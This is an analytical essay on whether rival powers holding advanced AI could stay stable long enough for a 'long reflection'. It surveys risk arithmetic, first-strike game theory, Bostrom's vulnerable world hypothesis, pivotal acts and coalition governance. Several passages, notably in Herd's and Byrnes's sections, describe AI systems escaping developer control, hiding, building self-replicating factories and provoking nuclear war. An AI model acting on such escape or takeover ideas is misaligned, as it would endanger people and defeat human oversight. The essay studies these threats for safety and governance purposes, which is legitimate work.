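# Whether a world of rival powers with advanced AI can stay stable long enough to deliberate

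## What the question is and how risk adds up over time

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or longer, in which people who no longer face extinction or collapse would work out what they value. They would do this before taking any large step they could not undo, such as settling other star systems or permanently fixing a single set of values. Ordinary life, science and politics would continue in the meantime. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), gave the idea its best-known form.

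EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that MacAskill once suggested in an interview. MacAskill wants so much time because people have often been wrong about morality. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects that people today hold beliefs that will look as bad to their descendants. Moral arguments of this kind have taken generations to win, so even a modest version of the proposal needs several decades without an interrupting catastrophe.

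Ord therefore argues that humanity should reach what he calls existential security before the reflection begins. *What is existential security* quotes him describing it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Critics doubt that the two stages can be separated so neatly. The EA Forum entry records the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself take large, irreversible decisions about global governance and space, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. MacAskill concedes part of this in what he calls the "lock-in paradox", the idea that some institutions must become permanent to prevent worse things from becoming permanent. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replied that any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could also freeze the world's values, and that MacAskill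 had not reckoned with that danger.

MacAskill wants no single power to run the world during the reflection. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks, a forum writer, quotes a passage calling for measures to stop any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer all the others. The proposal therefore needs a very long peace in a world where nobody can impose one. Advanced AI makes that combination harder to take for granted. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill writes that companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, and that the change will come too fast for societies to muddle through. He now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a halfway society well placed to reach a very good future. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes very low catastrophic risk and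 the ability to avoid war. The question is whether several states, firms or AI systems could hold powerful AI, with none able to overrule the rest, and still get through the decades that any such plan requires.

### Multipolar, unipolar and singleton

A world is multipolar when it contains two or more powerful actors and none of them can impose its will on all the others. The United States and China alone would be enough. In a unipolar world, one actor or coalition can overrule everyone else by force. A multipolar world would become unipolar if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its aims against every rival and to keep that position. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay about the years in which AI upsets the balance between nations, draws the same distinction and estimates the odds of each outcome. It gives a two-thirds chance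 that the leading AI project tries for a unipolar outcome, and expects three-quarters of such attempts to end in existential catastrophe, against a quarter of multipolar attempts. Together these figures imply roughly a 17% chance of a unipolar world, 25% of a multipolar one and 58% of catastrophe. They are one writer's guesses with no model behind them, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that a bid for dominance tempts a project to cut corners on safety.

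"Singleton" is a broader term than "unipolar". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough agents adopted and enforced on one another. A treaty that bound the United States and China so tightly that neither could break out would come close to Bostrom's definition, even if both kept their armies and neither could command the other. The dispute over a plural world is therefore partly about how tightly rivals would have to bind themselves to be safe.

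Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He pointed to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies, such as better surveillance, that might make a singleton easier to create. He argued that a good singleton would prevent dangerous arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. When one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. But he acknowledged that a bad singleton would remove all of these remedies, and that trying to create a singleton by force while others still hold real power would be dangerous.

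Plurality also means different things for states and for firms. States can threaten one another, sign treaties and send inspectors, and most of the literature on a stable multipolar world concerns them. Firms compete under governments that can regulate or merge them, but their competition can still be perverse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their effort between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. In the model, firms above a critical market size go on racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidation, regulation of resources and commitment devices can improve outcomes in some versions of the model, but all of these presuppose an authority above the firms.

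AI systems are harder to deal with when they act for no one, either because they have escaped their developers' control or because they pursue aims that nobody gave them. They have no capital city that a rival could threaten and no government that could sign an agreement for them. Such systems could multiply even in a world where one state dominated all the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised arrangements, describes a hopeful version in which many AI agents, people and mixtures of the two cooperate under shared protocols and norms, but it assumes that the agents have reason to follow those norms.

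### What counts as stable

Stability here requires three conditions at once: no war between great powers, no catastrophic misuse of technology or seizure of control by a small group or an AI system, and a population still able to deliberate about its future. An arrangement can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Great powers might keep the peace for a century while a private group releases an engineered pathogen. Europe before 1914 had parliaments, newspapers and lively argument about the good society, but still went to war.

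The opposite failure is a peace in which nobody can choose anything. Ord calls this a "world in chains". *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay on his and others' fears, describes it as a global totalitarian regime that surveillance and indoctrination have made impossible to resist. With no enemies inside or outside, such a regime would score perfectly on avoiding war and misuse, but it would be worthless as a setting for a long reflection.

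Deliberation can also fail gradually, without a tyrant taking over. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts decisive events, which are definite enough to picture and investigate, with harm that builds up through many separate uses and decisions, none of which reveals the whole process. If people slowly lost the habit or the means of thinking for themselves, no single year would count as the year of the disaster. Calculations of yearly risk suit wars, attacks and takeovers, but they would miss this kind of decline altogether.

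### How yearly risks add up

Let *h* be the annual risk, the chance that an arrangement fails catastrophically in a given year if it has not failed before. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *h*, and if the risk stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. The chance of lasting 100 years is about 37%, but cutting the risk to 0.1% a year raises it to about 90%. When the yearly risk is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on that risk multiplied by the number of years, so a reflection ten times as long needs a tenth of the yearly risk to have the same chance. For a 90% chance of success, the yearly risk can be at most about 0.2% over 50 years, or about 0.001% over 10,000 years.

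If the yearly risk stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of survival falls toward zero as the wait gets longer. If the risk falls quickly enough, that chance can level off well above zero. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. The chance of surviving the first decade is about 90%, the second about 95%, and the third about 98%. The figures for later decades approach 100% so quickly that the chance of surviving all of them levels off at about 82%, however long people wait.

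| Yearly risk | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A long wait therefore needs a risk that falls over time, not just a low one. With these numbers, a constant 0.1% annual risk adds up to less total risk than the halving path for about two centuries, and more after that. Someone who thinks AI systems could help finish the moral work in thirty years can accept a low, constant risk, but someone who takes seriously Ord's timescale of centuries cannot. *What is existential security* adds an exception for a constant risk that is minute, such as one in 100 trillion a year over a trillion years.

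In Ord's example, a risk held at 1% per century brings catastrophe after 100 centuries on average, whereas a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century leaves a better than 90% chance that catastrophe never happens. He thinks such a decline is easier to achieve than it sounds, because institutions and knowledge built in one century keep protecting the next, and the number of new dangerous technologies may be limited.

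*Survival Strategies* (2008) measures any falling path of risk by the number of years at the starting risk that would carry the same total danger. If the risk halves every decade, the first decade counts as ten years, the second as five, the third as two and a half, and so on, for a total of twenty. Half of the total danger falls in the first decade and three-quarters in the first two. If the risk halved only every thirty years, or if it halved every decade but started at 3%, the chance of lasting indefinitely would drop from 82% to about 55%. Risk may also rise, as pessimists about a plural world expect when dangerous technology spreads. An annual risk of 0.1% that doubled every decade would leave a 73% chance of surviving 50 years and only a 27% chance of surviving 70.

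Nobody knows which of these paths a multipolar world with advanced AI would follow, and it will take a long time to find out from experience. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, applies a standard statistical bound to a similar problem. After *E* years without a catastrophe, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly rates above about 3/*E*. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 30%. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and those 81 years rule out only rates above about 3.7%. If the true risk had been 1% a year throughout, there would still have been a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. Showing from the record alone that a yearly risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, so claims about stability have to rest on an account of what causes failure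 and what prevents it.

Forecasts give a rough starting estimate of the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters with strong records put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, and subject experts put it at 20%. Spread evenly over the period, that is between 0.1% and 0.3% a year. The two groups put the chance of human extinction at 1% and 6%, respectively. These forecasts predate today's AI systems and do not assume a multipolar world, so they provide little evidence about whether the annual risk would then rise or fall.

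The survival formula assumes that risk accumulates over time, but some risks do not. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk, a distinction it traces to Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and grows with the time spent in it. Step risk comes from moving into a new condition, the usual example being the first creation of superintelligence, and does not in general depend on how long the move takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to delaying superintelligence, which leaves more time to make the step safe but also more time for state risks to accumulate.

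People who disagree about whether to delay superintelligence often disagree about how risky the step to it would be. A rough calculation shows how much that risk matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the rise to superintelligence carries a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI. At a risk of 1% a year, waiting would take nearly 140 years to accumulate as much risk. If getting through the step safely would end the other risks, a ten-year delay at 1% a year lowers the total risk once the research it allows cuts the hazard of the step by more than about 7%. If the step carried only a 5% risk, no amount of research could offset the risk added by the same delay.

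Halting technological development does not bring the yearly risk down either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is not safe once any dangerous technology exists. Further development can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety, and the growth rate that minimises total risk in their model is typically positive. Freezing technology at a dangerous level during a period of reflection would correspond to one of the flat rows in the table, where the yearly risk stays constant.

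Writers give four main answers. Some expect rivalry to keep the risk high and want early decisive action, which in some versions is a "pivotal act" where one actor stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Others would deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A third group wants rivals to make agreements and verify compliance, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A for the United States and China. A fourth wants to defend against threats by spreading protective technology widely. They disagree about whether a lead in AI can become decisive before rivals respond, whether anyone can keep small groups and runaway systems from causing mass harm, whether rivals can keep agreements while the balance of power shifts, and whether people could still deliberate under peaceful competition.

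## The case that rival holders of powerful AI cannot coexist for long

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that even if researchers learn to make AI do what its owners want, disaster would probably follow once enough people owned such systems. Herd himself works on this problem, known as alignment, and writes that he is unsure about continuing until he better understands where success would lead.

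### From obedient AI to a first strike

Herd's argument starts from the claim that the first AGI will follow its owners' orders rather than act on the combined values of humanity. He thinks obedience is easier to build, partly because an obedient system lets its makers correct their mistakes as they go. He adds that people who run AI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. An obedient AI would not refuse to launch an attack, as one that cared about humanity at large might.

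He then argues that nobody is likely to stop such systems from spreading. Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not disable every rival's computers at once. Its owner would have to break into competing projects, sabotage them, and then monitor the whole world to prevent new ones. Such a campaign could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try it. A government would be more likely than a company to try, but the risk of a nuclear response would also be higher.

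If nobody acts, more and more people come to own AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it can do the research that produces its more capable successors. Sooner or later one of them orders a system to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and use the output to make itself smarter until it finds a weapon that works. Herd suggests that the factories could be underground or far from Earth. The possible attacks he lists include drone strikes on rival owners and data centres, faked messages that set off a nuclear exchange, and making the sun explode. Much of this is speculation, but the argument requires only that one method work, and Herd thinks it is easier to set off explosions by surprise than to stop them.

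Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. When people play repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can keep them cooperating. In Herd's version, the first attacker probably wins outright, so there is no later round in which to punish it. Ordinary societies also hold together because people need each other's help, but the owner of an AI that can run on more computers and operate its own robots would need much less help.

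The argument's weakest assumption is probably that a system could build an industrial base without anyone noticing. Factories need energy, materials and transport, and rivals with powerful AI of their own would be looking for such factories. If they found them in time, the system would lose the advantage of surprise and face a coalition of everyone it had threatened.

Herd also concedes that the number of rivals matters. He regards the nuclear standoff as a fairly close precedent, and notes that the world has survived it so far with only nine nuclear powers. He thinks people could survive a world in which a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, "but not indefinitely", unless the systems devised ways to cooperate that no human has yet thought of. He doesn't estimate how long this might last. A period of reflection lasting several decades might be compatible with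 his view, but one lasting many centuries almost certainly would not.

Herd also considers other solutions. A small group of owners with similar values might act together to stop further spread, or a loose coalition might use its AI systems to watch everyone else, perhaps with encryption to protect people's privacy. After a long discussion with readers, he concluded that none of their suggestions would work. In a later comment on the 2025 essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he wrote that the only viable long-term strategy was probably either to prevent such AI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take over.

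### Why attackers might have the advantage

Herd mostly asserts that the first attacker would win. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre tries to work out what would have to be true for this to happen. He begins with AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot defeat a hostile superintelligence and so must prevent anyone from switching one on. Tyre concludes that a preventive act is needed if conflict between powerful AI systems comes to depend on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and use cheaply or quietly.

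A technology favours the attacker when defending against it is harder than using it. It favours intelligence when a small advantage in skill makes up for a large shortage of resources. Tyre illustrates the second property with two AI systems that control fleets of drones, with "smartness" 100 and 150, and asks how many extra drones the duller system would need to match the other. If it needed only a few more, humans and their less capable AI systems could rely on their far greater resources. If no realistic number would be enough, being slightly behind could be fatal.

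Expensive weapons are easier to ban. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, so governments have been able to limit how many states possess them. Tyre contrasts them with a hypothetical weapon built from molecular machines for a few hundred dollars. Inspectors would be unable to find every workshop capable of making it.

Tyre thinks that all these conditions are likely to hold, because a defender has to be safe on every front and the attacker can choose the weakest one. If defence has a 90% chance of being stronger on any given front, and the fronts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten fronts favours the attacker. With twenty fronts, the chance is 88%. New technology also keeps adding fronts. Even if defence were stronger when AI first became able to do advanced science, Tyre expects that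 the next generation of systems would make the balance uncertain again within months.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes the same point. It calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it has often let attackers win historically. But the numbers can also favour the defender, because an attack with twenty stages gives the defender twenty chances to notice it, and a single alarm may be enough to bring retaliation. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly an attack does its damage and how much the victims can still do afterwards.

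Steve Byrnes, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. As Herd summarises it, Byrnes is mainly concerned that AI will escape human control and attack without restraint, above all by provoking a full nuclear exchange, before societies have had time to strengthen their defences. Herd finds this less likely than his own scenario because he expects the first systems to obey their owners, and the first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Better alignment would weaken Byrnes's argument more than Herd's, because it would remove most of the danger from escaped AI but do little about an owner who wanted to attack.

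### When it pays to strike first

A simple example shows how large the attacker's advantage has to be. Suppose two powers divide a prize worth 1, so each gets 0.5 if they stay at peace. War does 0.3 worth of damage to each side, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the side that attacks first wins with probability *p*, attacking first is worth *p* − 0.3 on average, and being attacked is worth 0.7 − *p*.

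At *p* = 0.9, attacking first is worth 0.6 and peace is worth 0.5, so a power does better by attacking even if it is certain its rival is peaceful. The victim gets −0.2 on average, so both sides have a strong reason to move first. If both rush to attack and each has an even chance of being first, each can expect only 0.2. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Herd describes. Dividing the prize differently would not help, because each side would want at least 0.6 of a prize worth only 1.

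At *p* = 0.6, attacking first is worth only 0.3, and neither side would attack a rival it trusted. But a power that waits and is attacked gets just 0.1. If it puts the chance of being attacked at *q*, and could get its own attack in first, then attacking beats waiting when

*q* > (0.8 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.2).

With *p* = 0.6, a power that would prefer peace will attack if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to attack, and its rival can reason the same way. Each side's preparations make the other more afraid, and war can follow even though neither side wants it.

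| Chance that the first attacker wins | Value of attacking first | Value of being attacked | Attack pays when the chance of being attacked is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | never high enough |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 | above 50% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.0 | above 20% |
| 80% | 0.5 | −0.1 | above zero |
| 90% | 0.6 | −0.2 | anything, even zero |

If each side loses 0.3 from war, Herd's prisoner's dilemma therefore requires the first attacker to win more than 80% of the time. Below that level peace is possible, but it needs more trust as the attacker's advantage grows. The losses from war matter just as much. If each side lost only 0.1, attacking would be better than peace whenever *p* was above 0.6. If each side lost 0.5, even certain victory would be worth no more than peace. Weapons that disable a rival but leave the prize intact could therefore be more destabilising than weapons that destroy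 it, and a guarantee of damaging retaliation makes peace easier to keep.

Rival powers would also face this choice repeatedly during a long reflection. If a power thinks there is a 2% chance each year that its rival will attack, then it should put the chance of an attack within 35 years at slightly over one half. If it cared mainly about who controlled the world in the end, and *p* were 0.6, attacking now would look better than staying peaceful throughout. This comparison exaggerates the temptation, since the power could also wait and see whether its rival became more threatening. But a small perceived risk each year can still add up to a serious one over the decades that a reflection needs.

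### What happens as the number of owners grows

Mutual fear is dangerous even between two powers, and the risk grows as more actors acquire the means to cause a catastrophe. If each actor has a 1% chance per year of committing a catastrophic act, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

The annual risk of catastrophe is about 5% with 5 actors, about 9% with 9 (the number of nuclear states), and about 63% with 100. Over fifty years, a world with two such actors would have a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and one with five would have an 8% chance.

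A 90% chance of lasting fifty years requires keeping the total risk of collapse below about 0.2% a year. Five actors could each contribute about 0.04%, but a hundred could each contribute only about 0.002%. A few governments could conceivably stay within the first limit, with secure command systems and constant contact between their leaders. It is much harder to see how a hundred separate owners could all stay within the second.

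The sum uses the same risk for every owner, but some are clearly more dangerous than others. If 99 out of 100 owners each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing catastrophe and the last one has a 5% chance, the total is still about 6% a year, nearly all of it from that one owner. In his replies to readers, Herd came to see this as the biggest problem. Ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner tends to strike first and control what comes afterwards. As the number of owners grows, so does the chance that one of them is unusually reckless or cruel.

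Danger from mutual fear could grow even faster. Five powers form 10 pairs that might go to war, while a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had a 0.01% chance of war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be about 0.1% with five powers and 39% with a hundred.

More owners could also make the world safer, because an aggressor would have more enemies. For this to work, according to Tyre, defence and material resources would have to count for more than surprise and intelligence, the best system could not be much more capable than the next best, and the systems could not conspire with one another. Each would then have a reason to help punish anyone who broke the peace, since it could not expect to defeat all the others. The threat of punishment might restrain a government that wanted to survive, but it would not restrain someone who did not care about surviving or prevent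 an attack that left nobody able to retaliate.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalises the argument to any sufficiently dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than to wise policy.

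Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before doing the research. If bombs had been easy to make, keeping the method secret would probably have been impossible. Bostrom imagines governments confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people who kept forbidden materials, and he treats this as the optimistic outcome.

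Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out acts that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have a wide variety of motives, so some will pursue their own interests at others' expense and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", will seek destruction even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade.

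He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability according to how the harm comes about.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction | A safe nuclear first strike | Global governance |
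| 2b | Many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution before its first use |

A world of a few states with powerful AI could have a type 2a vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates this kind with an altered Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had fairly secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a first attack, largely because neither could find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track, missiles easier to destroy on the ground and launches almost impossible to detect. The side that struck first might then have escaped nearly unharmed, and mutual fear could have led to all-out war. In the two-player example,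 such changes raise *p* and reduce the attacker's losses. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might one day have the same effect.

As powerful AI spread from governments to companies and individuals, the danger would become more like type 1, where the number of people is decisive. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and even the certainty of being caught would not deter them. By Bostrom's estimate, halving their number would cut the risk from a type 1 technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether such a technology would require thousands of destructive people to devastate civilisation or just one.

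Bostrom therefore looks for changes that would work against many kinds of threat. He doubts that people could or should stop all technological development, or that they could change human motives enough. He proposes two ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. One is preventive policing that lets states intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. Some threats would require both, since one state that failed to police its territory could endanger everyone else.

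To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take many years to build, but warning of a dangerous discovery might come only hours or days before it became usable. He also points out that the superpowers had managed only limited disarmament after decades of living with the danger of nuclear war. These are reasons to build the necessary institutions before anyone knows exactly what they will have to prevent.

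Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He gives no overall verdict on his two remedies. He acknowledges that universal surveillance could help despots and make people afraid to express unusual views, and that a captured world government could end political progress.

The hypothesis also does not imply that one country must rule. Bostrom accepts that a dominant superpower able to impose safety measures in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation. But a group of states could in principle do the same through an agreement they could enforce on one another, while each policed its own population. His argument is therefore strongest against a plural world in which states keep as much independence, and their citizens as much privacy, as they have today.

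### Two objections

A reader of Tyre's essay objected that very few weapons in history have favoured the attacker so strongly. Russia could attack Ukraine in many ways and still failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but success at sea would not have guaranteed victory in the war. Tyre's reasoning is weak here, because an attacker that wins on its chosen front may still lose everywhere else.

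Tyre was unsure how to answer. He suggested that attackers usually want territory or wealth, which limits how much they are willing to destroy, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough if it wanted only to annihilate Ukraine. He also suspected that history books are full of fairly even contests because very uneven ones end quickly or never begin. AI systems might fight more total wars if they aimed to eliminate future competitors. But Russia's restraint shows that a state can have an overwhelming weapon without using it. The case for inevitable conflict holds only if a weapon is decisive across the whole war and its owner would not be deterred by retaliation or by losing what they hoped to gain. Judging whether AI will put biological or cyber weapons of that kind within reach of small groups requires evidence beyond analogies with past wars.

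Another objection, from a reader of Herd's essay, is that two of his claims contradict each other. Herd says that the first owner of AGI would find it hard to stop its spread, and that whoever attacked first would probably win. But an attack that permanently defeated every rival would also stop the spread. If nobody can stop the spread, a successful attacker cannot prevent new rivals from appearing, and the advantage of attacking first is much smaller than Herd supposes.

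Herd agreed that the same capabilities would make both possible, but replied that an act can succeed and still be very difficult. If AI improves gradually, stopping its spread is likely to involve bloodshed, so decent people may put it off until it would be bloodier still. The worst actor may then be the one who finally stops the spread. The two-player example can represent this if owners differ in whose losses from war they count. At *p* = 0.9, an owner who counts only their own losses, at 0.3, values an attack at 0.6 and will strike. An owner who also counts the suffering of others, for total losses of 0.6, values the attack at 0.3 and will wait.

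This answer removes the contradiction but changes the argument. The main danger is now that the least scrupulous owner has an incentive to attack, rather than that every owner does, as in a true prisoner's dilemma. A world with a few cautious governments could therefore be much safer than one with many private owners, if the governments stayed cautious and kept control of their systems. This answer also meets only part of the objection, because a ruthless attacker who could not prevent new AI projects would win only temporarily.

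The discussion also led Herd to revise his second step. In a later addition to the essay, he wrote that the dangers of letting self-improving AI spread seemed so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably try to prevent its spread, even at considerable risk. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits broadly enough to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little violence as possible.

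## The case for early decisive action

If rivals with powerful AI cannot coexist for long, it may seem wise to bring the most dangerous capabilities under one authority while few actors have them, and to deliberate afterwards. Several writers reach some version of this conclusion, most of them reluctantly. They disagree mainly about who the authority should be and how much force it may use.

### The pivotal act

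Yudkowsky gives the most drastic version of this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argues that the ability to build AGI would spread quickly, because GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading project gaining that ability. An agreement among the biggest actors to hold back would only delay this, he argues, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

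Yudkowsky argues that building a safe but weak AI would not help. He compares it to a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop a careless competitor six months later. He argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines that hunt down the chips. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment and would be needlessly hard to make safe. He chose it to slightly overestimate how much power a real pivotal act would need. He thinks every act that would work is too extreme for respectable politics.

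The example therefore serves mostly as a test for alignment research. Yudkowsky asks whether a proposed method could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world, and he finds that most proposals fail. He also denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, meaning ones a harmless AI could carry out, because any system powerful enough to stop every other project would be dangerous. The method would have to work the first time, since a serious failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks researchers are not on course to achieve even that. His argument supports acting early, but it more strongly supports doubting that anyone could do so safely.

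Destroying the chips once would gain little time, because factories could make more and engineers could design new chips that the machines did not recognise. Whoever carried out the act would have to keep watching the world's computers and deciding which ones people could own, and would soon be doing much of the work of a government.

### When the first builder becomes a government

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without planning to. They assume that alignment works, so someone has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control every later system the AGI helped build. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army and disarm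 other powers without bloodshed. It might also stop anyone else from catching up, in which case it would give power back only if it chose to.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how well the project can manage without outside suppliers, and who builds the AGI. A company starts out far weaker than its own government, which can monitor it and take it over. A government project answers to no higher authority, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. These threats would be less effective against a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain and included most strong countries.

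MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless think that the possibility of world government strengthens the case for such a coalition, because the other members could resist a government that turned authoritarian. They would admit only democracies and fix each country's weighted share of the votes, so that no country could win control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, like the first agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat, so that people could design a permanent one after more thought and with help from AI. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the AI's weights or bomb the project. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly and do not claim that the plan would be best all things considered.

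MacAskill and Hadshar support their preference for several governments with a simple calculation. They suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is then 20% with one leader in charge, but only 0.16% (0.2⁴) if four leaders would all have to agree. The gap widens over time. If leaders changed ten times over 50 years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 89% with one country in charge and 1.6% with four.

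But if any two of the four leaders could seize control together, the risk at any one time would be 18%, only slightly lower than with one leader. The calculation also assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently. A reader of the note objected that political movements cross borders, so a single faction could capture several member governments and leave the world with one point of failure. The coalition would therefore need rules that let any one member block a seizure of power, and members different enough that they would not all turn authoritarian together.

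Other supporters of a coalition put more emphasis on winning. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes this plan but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that no state could safely let a rival reach superintelligence first if it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

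### Matolcsi's pause after unipolarity

In *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026), David Matolcsi connects early dominance more directly to a long reflection. He predicts that one authority will probably gain something like a worldwide monopoly on violence within 50 years. That authority could be a victorious country, a coalition formed by agreement, or an AI that nobody controls. Countries might keep their sovereignty in everything except military matters and the building of more powerful AI.

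Matolcsi's main argument is that the alternative to a single military authority is hard to believe. Hostile powers would go on pointing missiles at one another forever while they built better AI, carried their armies into space, and eventually commanded superintelligences the size of planets. In all that time, either nobody would gain a large enough lead to disarm the others, or everyone who did would decline to use it. He doesn't rule this out, but considers it much less stable than a world with one military power.

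Matolcsi then considers the ending of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and countries eventually hand power to trustworthy AI systems. He complains that it skips over how the nine nuclear powers would be disarmed and how small countries would be kept from using AI-enabled science to build new weapons. Countries could try to defend themselves against such weapons, but he doubts that voters would accept living in bunkers or having protective nanomachines injected into their bodies because of a small country's weapons programme. He expects them to demand that someone stop the programme.

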